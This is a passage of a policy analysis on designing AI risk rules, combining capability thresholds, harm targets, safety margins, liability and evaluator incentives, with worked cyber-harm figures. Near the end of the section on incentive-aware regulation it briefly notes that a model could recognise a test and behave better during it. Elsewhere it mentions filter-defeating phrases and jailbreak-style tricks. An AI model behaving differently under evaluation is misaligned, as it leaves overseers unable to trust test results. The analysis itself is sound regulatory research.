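A capability threshold is easier to check, while a probability-of-harm target limits the harm itself. A mixed rule uses each to make up for the other's weakness. Regulators and researchers have developed four main designs.

### A target that sets the capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first choose a probability-of-harm target and use it to set a capability threshold. This requires a risk model that estimates how much harm to expect at each level of ability. The company would then rely mainly on the capability threshold, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

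In the simplest case, a regulator can run the calculation backwards. Suppose it will accept at most $100 million a year in added damage from one type of attack. (This is a cap on expected harm, a close relative of a probability-of-harm target.) If criminals with access to the model make 10,000 attempts a year and each success costs $500,000, then

highest acceptable rise in the chance of success = $100 million ÷ (10,000 × $500,000) = 2 percentage points

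Specialists then judge which test score corresponds to a rise of 2 points, and that score becomes the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to consider the target when setting the threshold, but not to be bound by it. A company might keep a threshold that allows more risk than the target does, because the capabilities have large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. This leaves room for sensible judgement, but it also makes it easy for a company to ignore a result it dislikes.

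### The 2026 harmonisation model

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to work out common minimum thresholds for all frontier developers, so that no company would feel pressure to match a competitor's weaker one. For cyberattacks, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to sabotage on a national scale, and estimate what an AI model would add to each:

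added harm = s × extra attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The multiplier s depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public online access, and 2 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers get access, s ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for hostile states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

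For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. They put the chance of success at 60 percent because Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, completed 6 out of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. At $4 million per success, the extra attempts would cost $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types of attack is $67.9 billion, with nearly three quarters from common attacks such as phishing and email fraud.

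The table shows how the total changes with the type of release and with the estimate of what cybercrime costs already.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
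| Anyone, online, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion a year. They take that amount from California's law, although the law applies it to damage from a single incident. The figures exceed it at every baseline for every form of public access, but at no baseline for access by vetted customers.

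Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their inputs are assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten attack types so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the release multipliers. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. The total for public access would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive use of AI cancelled half the added harm from common attacks, and to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of it.

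The 60 percent chance of success is also doubtful. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied the chances of completing each stage of an attack on a large company, they got 8.4 percent. Using that figure would cut the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the total would still be about $52 billion.

The figure for public access therefore stays above $1 billion if only one of these assumptions changes. It falls to about $0.55 billion if they all change together, with the lowest cybercrime estimate, an 8.4 percent chance of success and defences that cancel all the added harm from common attacks.

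### The cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step attack at a rate testers can distinguish from zero. The testers must fix the tools and the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. This threshold is the lowest of several proposed, with higher ones for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts.

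To avoid deciding a case on a fluke, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the statistical method they specify, that happens as soon as one attempt succeeds, however many fail. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, and, as with the NOAEL, a smaller study is more likely to find nothing. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300.

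This threshold wasn't derived from the target. Anterola and colleagues say it would stand even if their harm figures changed, because it marks the point at which models went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. That point is clear and checkable, but it isn't based on any judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

Their harm figures are more useful for deciding who should have access. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. To bring that down to $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. To check whether a company had done so, auditors would need to know how often criminals pass its identity checks, get around its filters or take over a customer's account, and some of that information may not be public.

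### Why biology has no threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't derive a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check an estimate against past cases. There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated corporate network. A usable test would have to cover an attack from planning to release, be hard enough that current models don't already get the highest score, and give results that other laboratories have confirmed.

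Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 improved experts' scores on written laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Outsiders can't repeat the trials, and because the samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, the rise and the fall may both be noise.

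Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would like to have. Specialists would estimate a range for the uplift at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine these ranges in thousands of simulations. A model would cross the threshold if at least a tenth of the simulations showed the chance of success doubling, for example. The uplift would have to come from the practical stages, such as obtaining materials, because models already score near the maximum on tests of planning knowledge.

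The estimate would also have to allow for alternative routes. An attacker with three independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of working, has about a 27 percent chance of completing it. A risk model that included only one route would make the attack look much harder than it is.

### Two limits with a band between them

British safety regulation sets an upper and a lower limit on risk and requires continuous improvement between them. In 1986, the chairman of an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. In HSE's terms, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but want it kept under review and reduced where possible. They accept a risk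 when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

For a member of the public near a nuclear plant, the limits are yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's advice for sites where a major accident is possible, repeats that risks between the limits are tolerable only on this condition.

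The lower limit works much like a no-effect threshold, because the operator needs no further precautions below it. But HSE doesn't claim that risks below the limit are zero. It compares the limit, 1 in a million, with the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

An AI regulator could use the same bands for the chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack within a year. It would block a model above 1 in 10,000 and require nothing more of one below 1 in a million. A model at 1 in 100,000 would need every reasonably practicable safeguard. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing one death. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll from this model is 10 deaths a year. A filter that halves the risk is then worth £5 million a year, so the developer would have to install one that cost £3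 million.

But if the attack would kill 1,000 people, the same filter is worth only £5,000 a year, and the developer could probably refuse to install it. The duty to keep reducing risk is therefore weak for rare disasters unless they are enormous. HSE partly corrects for this by placing a higher value on reducing risks that people particularly dislike.

The British limits also describe the risk to one person. Most of the public doesn't live near a nuclear plant, but a frontier model could endanger everyone. If each of 8 billion people faced a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, which few people would call broadly acceptable. A yearly 1 in a million chance of killing all of humanity at once would give each person the same risk. An AI regulator would therefore need a separate limit for large disasters.

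ALARP is also vague. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what it means. In the key case, from 1949, the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine operator could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, and held that a court must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have spent another month testing a model than whether a mine operator should have installed timber supports. Koessler and colleagues report that critics also blame ALARP for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

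HSE described another combination in 2001, for chemicals at work. If scientists could identify a safe level of exposure, regulators based the limit on it. If they couldn't, as with some causes of cancer and asthma, regulators considered costs and benefits and set a limit that good practice could achieve. An AI regulator could choose a type of rule for each harm in the same way. It might use capability thresholds for attacks that require many difficult steps, and limits on total harm for fraud.

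### A sequence of filters

Koessler and colleagues use compute, capability and risk for different purposes. Compute, which a developer knows first, identifies models for closer scrutiny and early precautions, such as better security. Capability tests determine when a developer must add safeguards or pause. Estimates of risk should have more influence as they become more reliable.

A regulator could apply a compute threshold, a capability threshold and a risk estimate in that order. If developers train 200 models in a year, perhaps 20 exceed the compute threshold and five of those cross the capability threshold. Only those five need a full risk estimate, which the regulator would consider alongside other evidence. At the $10,000 per scenario that SaferAI spent on ransomware, estimating nine scenarios per model would cost $450,000 for the five models and $18 million for all 200. Developers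 would have to keep strict safeguards in place during the weeks specialists spent estimating the risk, or the public would be exposed to the model before anyone knew how risky it was.

The weakness of a compute filter is that nobody has to test a model it misses, and each added step is another chance to miss a dangerous model. If each of the three steps catches 90 percent of the dangerous models that reach it, the whole sequence catches only 73 percent.

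Looser early filters and random checks would both help. If 10 of the 180 models below the compute threshold were dangerous, testing nine at random would give a 41 percent chance of including at least one dangerous model. A regulator could also require a risk estimate for any model with a very large number of users, regardless of its capabilities. This would cover models like System X, the widely used model in the first section's example.

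### A requirement that no estimate can waive

Aviation regulators combine their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour with a fixed design rule. Under American and European standards for large aircraft, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. An engineer might estimate that a flight computer will fail once in 2 billion hours, which meets the limit. But if losing that computer would bring down the aircraft, the design still isn't allowed. Two computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours would satisfy both rules if they fail independently, because the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

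The fixed rule protects passengers when the estimate is wrong. If engineers overlooked a fault and the single computer actually fails once in a million hours, nothing else keeps the aircraft in the air when it does. A second computer would still work unless it had the same fault.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also treats probabilities as only one factor in its decisions, an approach it calls "risk-informed". An operator who wants to change a plant generally has to show that the added risk is small, but must also keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins. Koessler and colleagues note that the NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, to help judge whether plants need new requirements.

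Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a general safety goal. For AI, a regulator could require at least two independent safeguards to stop users from getting help with a mass-casualty weapon, regardless of the developer's risk estimate. If a filter misses 1 percent of dangerous requests and identity checks miss 1 percent of malicious customers, both fail in about one in 10,000 attempts. Someone who finds a phrase that defeats the filter still has to pass the identity check.

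It is harder to show that safeguards are independent for AI than for aircraft parts. A trick that makes a model ignore its training may also fool a filter built from the same model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards and isn't subject to identity checks, so a strict two-safeguard rule would also ban developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered, even if the best estimate of the added risk was tiny. That ban could have very large consequences, which no one has weighed.

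### When the threshold and the estimate disagree

The figures from Anterola and colleagues include a conflict in each direction.

| | Mythos Preview, for vetted customers only | A model that never completes the attack, with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | 6 successes in 10: above the threshold | 0 successes in 10: below the threshold |
| Estimated added harm per year | $0.32 billion: below $1 billion | $49.9 billion: above $1 billion |

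The two rules conflict less over Mythos Preview than they appear to, because crossing the capability threshold requires added safeguards, and restricting access to vetted customers is one of them. The harm estimate is low only because it assumes that this safeguard works. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting cuts the exposure from gangs that attack large companies to 0.9 percent of its level under public release. If vetting cut it only to 5 percent, the estimate would rise to about $1.05 billion and exceed the limit. The capability threshold should therefore prevail until independent auditors have measured how well the vetting works. After that, a low estimate could justify lighter safeguards.

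The weaker model is below the threshold because the test measures the ability to break into a corporate network. Nearly all of the model's estimated harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, which the test doesn't cover. The estimate is probably too high, because Anterola and colleagues removed only the harm from attacks on large companies and assumed that the weaker model would help with phishing as much as Mythos Preview does. But the estimate would have to be about 50 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. Even if AI helped defenders enough to cancel three quarters of the harm from common attacks, about $12.7 billion would remain.

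In this case the estimate should take priority, but the response should fit the source of the harm. Limits on bulk messages and fake accounts would make more sense than safeguards against network attacks. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest comparing risk directly with the target as a backup, in case a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or out of date.

A mixed rule should specify in advance which part prevails when the two disagree, because otherwise a developer can choose the result it prefers. The next table uses invented figures. It assumes that the capability test and the risk estimate each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

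| When the developer must act | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| When the capability test flags the model | 20% | 10% |
| When both flag it | 36% | 1% |
| When either flags it | 4% | 19% |

In practice, the errors would overlap, because specialists base their risk estimates partly on capability tests. Acting when either the test or the estimate flags a model would therefore miss more than 4 percent of dangerous models. It is still the better rule for temporary safeguards and further investigation, whose burdens are small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. A regulator might reasonably want both to flag a model before permanently banning it.

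### How large should the safety margin be?

The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice has to cover weak tests and failing safeguards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it should also allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, but companies often leave the margin out.

Suppose the limit is $1 billion of harm a year, and specialists think that later improvements could double a model's harm, weak testing could have understated it by a factor of three, and failing safeguards could double it again. If all three happened together, the harm would be 12 times the estimate, so a cautious regulator would approve only models with an estimate below $83 million. If the errors are independent, they will seldom all be that large at once, so dividing the limit by a little over four gives similar confidence and raises the cutoff to about $230 million. Mythos Preview with vetted customers,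 at an estimated $320 million, would exceed both cutoffs.

HSE's general principle is that measures should become stricter as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible. This gives a developer a reason to gather better evidence, because a more certain estimate needs a smaller safety margin.

Safety margins can also build up unnoticed in a mixed rule. Suppose the modellers choose inputs that overstate the harm tenfold, the regulator makes the target ten times stricter, and the testers set a pass mark with another tenfold margin. The final rule is then 1,000 times stricter than it would be without margins, though each group meant to add only a factor of ten. It is better for the modellers to give their best estimate with a range, and for the regulator to apply a single published margin at the end.

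### When attackers, defences or users change

A threshold derived from a target is correct only under the conditions assumed in the calculation. The next table uses the limit of $100 million a year from the start of this section.

| Change | Attempts per year | Damage per success | Highest acceptable rise in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $500,000 | 2 points |
| The number of attackers doubles | 20,000 | $500,000 | 1 point |
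| Better backups halve the damage | 10,000 | $250,000 | 4 points |
| Ten times as many attackers use the model | 100,000 | $500,000 | 0.2 points |

The capability threshold must tighten as more attackers use the model and can loosen as defences improve. Anterola and colleagues point out that AI may increase the number of attempts, since a system that works without supervision could let one criminal launch far more attacks. The regulator therefore can't treat the number of attempts as fixed when deciding how much capability to allow.

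At some point the threshold becomes too low to test. If success in the test carried over directly to real attacks, showing that a model succeeds less than 0.2 percent of the time would take about 1,500 failed attempts in a row. It may then be more practical to limit who can use the model than to lower the threshold further.

Test conditions also have to be updated over time. In the study that introduced the 32-step attack, models made up to 59 percent more progress with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. As computing gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford more than 100 million tokens, and a model that fails with 100 million may succeed with more.

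The baseline for comparison, however, should stay fixed. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a company crosses if its models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend. They insist on measuring the trend over a fixed period. If progress doubled in speed every year, it would be eight times as fast after three years, but a company that updated its baseline every year would only ever measure a doubling and would never cross the threshold.

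Frequent changes would make a threshold less predictable, so a regulator could review it on fixed dates and change it earlier only if an important input, such as the number of attacks, had at least doubled or halved.

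## How does the choice of rule change what developers measure and report?

A developer that needs permission to release a model will tend to choose the tests the model is most likely to pass. Suppose a regulator wants to approve only systems that fail dangerously in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Under Rule A, the system passes if the developer's tests find no failure. Under Rule B, it passes only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below 2 percent. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule for a dangerous system that fails 3 percent of the time and a safe one that fails 0.1 percent of the time.

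| Tests | Rule A, dangerous system | Rule A, safe system | Rule B, dangerous system | Rule B, safe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 149 | 1% | 86% | 1% | 86% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 74% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 37% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Under Rule A, both developers do best by running the fewest tests the regulator will accept, because even the safe system will eventually fail a test, and one failure blocks it. Under Rule B, nobody can pass with fewer than 149 tests, because with fewer, even a clean record would leave a 2 percent failure rate plausible. Beyond that point, more testing generally helps the safe developer, though not at every step. With 235 tests, a single failure still blocks its system, which passes 79 percent of the time, while with 236 the rule allows one failure and the system passes 98 percent of the time.

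Suppose permission is worth $10 million and each test costs $2,000. Under Rule A, the dangerous developer can spend $20,000 on ten tests for a 74 percent chance of $10 million. Under Rule B, it would have to spend $298,000 for a 1 percent chance, worth about $100,000, so it would do better not to apply. But the safe developer would gain about $1 million in expected value by spending another $302,000 to run 300 tests instead of 149.

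A capability threshold works roughly like Rule A when the developer may go ahead unless testers find the capability. Like the NOAEL, Rule A is biased towards small studies. But the rules differ in who has to prove what, and a regulator could also apply Rule B to a capability threshold.

### How an estimate drifts below the target

A probability-of-harm target has the opposite weakness. Many of the inputs to the estimate are judgements, so a developer can choose low values for them. It can't easily pass by doing too little, because it has to produce an estimate.

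Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a developer's honest estimate, found by multiplying five probabilities, is 3 in 10,000. If the developer lowers each probability by a fifth, the result falls to 0.98 in 10,000 and the AI model passes. A reviewer would struggle to object to any one of these changes, since specialists often disagree by far more than a fifth. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use this uncertainty to get the answer they want and make it look plausible. They add that the temptation is somewhat weaker when a company uses the target only to set a capability threshold, because the link between the estimate and the release decision is then less obvious.

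A developer can also leave scenarios out of its risk estimate. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that many current methods may produce only lower bounds, because modellers can cover only some of the ways a system could cause harm. If ten scenarios are equally risky and a developer models two of them, its total is a fifth of what it should be, even if both estimates are perfect. A company can still use a lower bound to compare safeguards, but not to show that a system's risk is under a limit.

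A developer under Rule A has a reason to look for less evidence, while a developer under a probability-of-harm target has a reason to interpret its evidence generously. A regulator can correct the first problem fairly mechanically, by setting the number of tests and the level of confidence, but correcting the second requires somebody to dispute the developer's judgements.

### Lower penalties for better evidence

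Governments can also make companies pay for harm after it occurs. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, ask how to set such penalties so that a company investigates a product properly before launching it. They open with a 2019 California judgment that required the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint sold decades earlier. The case depended on what paint makers had known about the danger. Poggi and Strulovici suggest that a regulator may find it easier to judge how well a company investigated than what it privately believed.

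In their model, a company starts with a private belief about whether its product is dangerous. It then pays to watch a noisy signal that gradually reveals the truth, and it can stop at any time to launch the product or abandon it. The regulator can impose a penalty only if damage occurs, and the penalty is capped at less than the damage. Once damage occurs, the regulator sees how strong the company's evidence of safety was at launch.

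An invented example shows why the cap matters. A product would earn a company $100 million and be worth $200 million to society, but it has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The largest possible penalty is $500 million. The company could test further for $38 million. There is a 90 percent chance that the results would lower the estimated chance of damage to 1 percent. Otherwise they would raise it to 91 percent, and the company would abandon the product. The table gives the expected gain in millions of dollars.

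| | Launch now | Test further, and launch only if the results are reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Company, if the penalty is always $500 million | 50 | 47.5 |
| Company, if strong evidence cuts the penalty to $100 million | 50 | 51.1 |
| Society | −800 | 52 |

If the penalty is the same in every case, the company launches without further tests, even though society loses heavily on average. The regulator can make testing worthwhile, and so get more care, by cutting the penalty for companies with strong evidence, because only a company that has done the tests can get the reduction.

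Poggi and Strulovici prove more generally that a flat penalty set at the maximum always produces too little investigation if the ratio of possible damage to society's benefit is larger than the ratio of the maximum penalty to the company's profit. The regulator can get more investigation with a penalty that falls as the evidence gets stronger, without first asking companies how dangerous they think their products are. Under any such penalty, companies that privately think their products are riskier gather more evidence before launching.

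The result applies less well to rare catastrophes. If the chance of damage is 1 in 10,000, the full $500 million penalty costs the company only $50,000 on average, so waiving it would not repay $38 million of testing. For harms that rare, a regulator has to examine the evidence before release, which brings its own difficulty. In an example from Poggi and Strulovici, companies pay a charge whether or not damage occurs, and the maker of the riskier product launches with weaker evidence than the maker of the safer one.

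### Which requirements can companies get around?

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies permission given before a product goes on sale. A developer pays to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may earn, up to a maximum. The regulator, which can test the system but can't look inside it, wants every developer that breaks the rule to expect a loss and stay away, and every developer that meets the rule to expect a profit.

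For a simple pass-or-fail test, a non-compliant developer stays away if

chance that it passes ≤ cost of applying ÷ value of permission

In the example that opened this section, a system with a failure rate just over 2 percent has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing 149 tests. Permission is worth $10 million, so the chance of getting it is worth about $500,000, but the tests cost $298,000. The regulator would have to charge about $200,000 more to make applying unprofitable.

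The usual 95 percent confidence level is therefore too weak for a very valuable product. If permission were worth $1 billion, a non-compliant developer's 5 percent chance of passing would be worth $50 million. If each test cost $2,000 and there were no other charge, the regulator would have to require 359 clean tests to deter that developer. The tests would cost $718,000, slightly more than the developer's 0.07 percent chance of passing would be worth. The safe system would pass all 359 tests only 70 percent of the time, so its developer would want to run more tests, with a few failures allowed.

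Singh and colleagues' main finding is that a regulator can enforce a requirement perfectly in this way only if the results that break it meet two conditions. Any blend of two sets of results that break the rule must also break it, and borderline cases between breaking and meeting the rule must count as violations. Mathematicians call a set with these properties convex and closed, and specialists in imprecise probability call it a "credal set".

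Checklists often let a developer pass by combining models that would each fail. Suppose a rule requires a developer's rate of harmful answers to stay below 3 percent on each of two topics, cyberattacks and biology. One model gives harmful answers to 4 percent of the cyberattack questions and none of the biology questions, and another does the reverse, so each breaks the rule. But if the developer sends each question to one of the two at random, with both equally likely, its service gives harmful answers to 2 percent of the questions on each topic and passes, even though neither model has become safer.

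Whether this counts as cheating depends on the reason for the rule. If the regulator only cares about the number of harmful answers of each kind, the blended service meets both limits. If it set the limits to keep badly flawed models off the market, the developer has evaded that purpose. The regulator could forbid every blend of two forbidden models, but it would also have to reject a single model that gave 2 percent harmful answers of each kind. Or it could limit the sum of the two rates, which is 4 percent for each model and for the blend.

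The result does not favour either kind of AI rule outright. A limit on expected harm or on the probability of a stated harm has the right mathematical form because it limits a single average, and so does a capability threshold at a stated success rate. A rule that a model must *never* succeed lacks this form, because no number of tests can distinguish a success rate of zero from one that is very slightly higher. Any rule that requires a model to add no harm at all has the same problem. A company policy with a separate capability threshold for each danger is a checklist, which a developer could exploit by blending models, but only if the models had different weaknesses.

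In one of several small tests of the idea, a provider mixed three forbidden patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator who checked the mixture against each pattern separately approved it, while one who checked it against all possible blends rejected it. In another test, the rule allowed a gap of at most 0.6 between how an AI system treated two groups. Providers took part only if their gap was 0.45 or less, because the regulator's statistic overstated small gaps. The rule therefore kept violators out but also discouraged some providers that complied.

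These results depend on the assumptions that developers maximise profit and know how their own systems perform, and that tests reveal how a system behaves in use. The scheme would fail if a model recognised a test and behaved better during it.

### What companies do near a threshold

Reporting thresholds have long affected what the public learns under American environmental law. Factories must report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. For most chemicals, a factory must report only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

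The register records how much of a chemical factories release, but a factory has to report only if the amount it handles reaches a threshold. Suppose 100 factories each use 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year and release 5 percent of it, for a total of 52,500 pounds. If each factory then cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, which is below the threshold, actual releases would fall by about 6 percent, to 49,500 pounds, but the register would show none.

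Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used data from Massachusetts to estimate how such thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from right-to-know data, which academics, regulators and campaigners use to judge factories' environmental performance. A factory may drop out of the register because it is trying to avoid reporting, because it has found a cleaner process, which the law was partly meant to encourage, or because it had a bad year for sales. The register alone doesn't show the reason. When regulators lowered the mercury threshold to 10 pounds in 2000 and the lead threshold to 100 pounds in 2001, more factories had to report, so recorded releases could rise even if pollution didn't.

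A register of AI models above a compute threshold would have the same problem. If developers began to train models at 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the number of registered models would fall, though the models might be just as capable.

The AI developer Cohere predicted in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds could lead developers to game them instead of addressing risks. It also noted that people disagree about how to count operations. For example, a company might use 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the main training run and 0.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to refine the model afterwards. The model would exceed the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> only if the refinement counted. Cohere had an interest in the question, since it builds models that such rules might cover.

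There appears to be no documented case of a developer shrinking a training run to stay under a legal threshold. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many developers don't publish how much computing power they use. But developers may have had little reason to do it. Complying with the duties above the European threshold costs little compared with the value of a leading model, so few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid them.

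Chipmakers have had a stronger reason to adjust their products. In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of AI chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which put it under the limit. Nvidia broke no law, but the US tightened the rule a year later. The case shows how quickly a company will design around a precise technical threshold when access to a large market depends on it.

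### Why companies move their own thresholds

A company that writes its own policy doesn't need to design around a threshold, because it can change the threshold. It is most likely to do so when one of its models is close to the threshold and a competitor is close behind.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a model of this kind of race. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. A company that skips safety precautions works 1.5 times as fast, but has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model values the prize per unit of time, so winning sooner is worth more. Leaving out the direct cost of safety work, one company's expected gains are:

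| | If the rival is careful | If the rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 50 | 0 |
| The company skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

Each company gains by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. When both skip them, each expects 37.5, rather than the 50 it would expect if both were careful. These figures exclude harm to the public. A company in this position may believe in its safety threshold and still feel unable to keep to it.

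Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy fits this picture only in part, because fear of less careful rivals was just one of its reasons. One company's reasons also can't show how much competition matters in general. A revision may instead be an honest correction, because a company that sets a threshold years before the model exists will sometimes put it in the wrong place. One way to tell a correction from a response to competition is to ask whether the company has learned something new about the danger or only about its competitors.

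Competition can weaken either kind of rule, but the weakening is easier to notice with a capability threshold. If a company deletes or raises a threshold, critics can compare the two versions and demand an explanation, as they did with Anthropic. With a probability-of-harm target, the company can keep a target of "1 in 10,000" in its policy for years while its estimates become more optimistic.

A target for marginal risk can also allow more risk over time, even if its text stays the same and companies estimate risk honestly. Suppose each company's policy lets it release a model up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten successive releases, the latest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model available at the start, even though every company followed its policy.

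A regulator could limit opportunistic changes to a company's thresholds by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. The company could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't loosen the rule for a model that was nearly finished.

### Making the business prove its case

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, uses both kinds of rule. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list, unless the exposure is low enough. For chemicals that cause cancer, the exemption uses a probability-of-harm target. The exposure must pose no significant risk, which state regulations generally define as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For chemicals that harm reproduction, the exemption uses a no-effect threshold with a safety margin, so the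 exposure must be low enough that 1,000 times as much would have no observable effect.

Lead is on the list for both cancer and reproductive harm. The state's level is 15 micrograms a day by mouth for cancer and 0.5 micrograms a day for reproductive harm, so the no-effect rule is 30 times as strict here. But neither approach is stricter by nature. With a margin of 30 instead of 1,000, the two levels would have been almost the same.

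More unusually, the law puts the burden of proof on a business sued for failing to warn, which must show that the exposure was low enough not to require a warning. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and a private citizen who sues successfully keeps a quarter of it.

Under an ordinary chemical law, a company can usually keep selling a product until the government sets a limit, so it benefits when arguments about the science delay that limit. Under Proposition 65, if the state has not set a level, the company has to prove its own figure in court. A published "safe harbour" level removes that burden, which gives industry a reason to want the state to set one.

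David Roe, who helped write the law, has argued that its burden of proof made California set standards much faster than the federal government had. The state has published more than 300 safe harbour levels, which is consistent with his argument, but about 900 chemicals are on the list, so most still have no level. California could also draw on existing assessments by federal agencies and other scientists, and a level that triggers only a warning is easier to agree on than one that bans a product. The burden of proof probably helped, but we can't tell by how much from the number of levels alone.

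A warning costs very little and the law doesn't penalise unnecessary ones, so many businesses put up a sign without measuring anything. Californians see cancer warnings in car parks, hotels and coffee shops, and can't tell from them which dangers are serious and which are negligible. If AI developers could satisfy a rule by declaring that a model might have a dangerous capability, they would probably all declare it and stop testing. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" announcement about Astra was informative partly because the company also paused some internal work, which was a real sacrifice. A regulator that shifts the burden of proof should therefore impose real duties on developers who say they can't rule out a capability.

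### Who checks the developer, and who pays the checker?

Independent evaluators can help under both kinds of rule, but their work differs. Under a capability threshold, they mainly need access to the model and enough time to bring out its abilities, whereas under a probability-of-harm target they need to question the developer's risk model. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling suggested that developers produce at least the basic risk models, which outsiders would then check, challenge or extend with their own information. They also wanted to bar organisations from auditing a developer they had previously sold services to. The workshop paper suggests assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one.

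How evaluators are paid matters as much as whether they are independent. Bova and colleagues model a market in which governments require AI companies to hire private evaluators. Each evaluator can invest in good detection methods or save the money and miss nearly everything. In the model, companies know which kind of evaluator they have before they decide how careful to be.

Suppose good methods cost an evaluator 1 per company, and the government pays 3. Under what Bova and colleagues call a "bounty incentive", the government pays only when the evaluator catches unsafe behaviour. An evaluator with good methods deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and loses 1. One with poor methods also catches nobody but loses nothing. Evaluators therefore all switch to poor methods, and companies stop being careful. Bova and colleagues recommend paying evaluators unless the government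 finds that they missed something they should have caught. An evaluator with good methods then earns 3 − 1 = 2, while one with poor methods loses its fee whenever the government discovers a miss.

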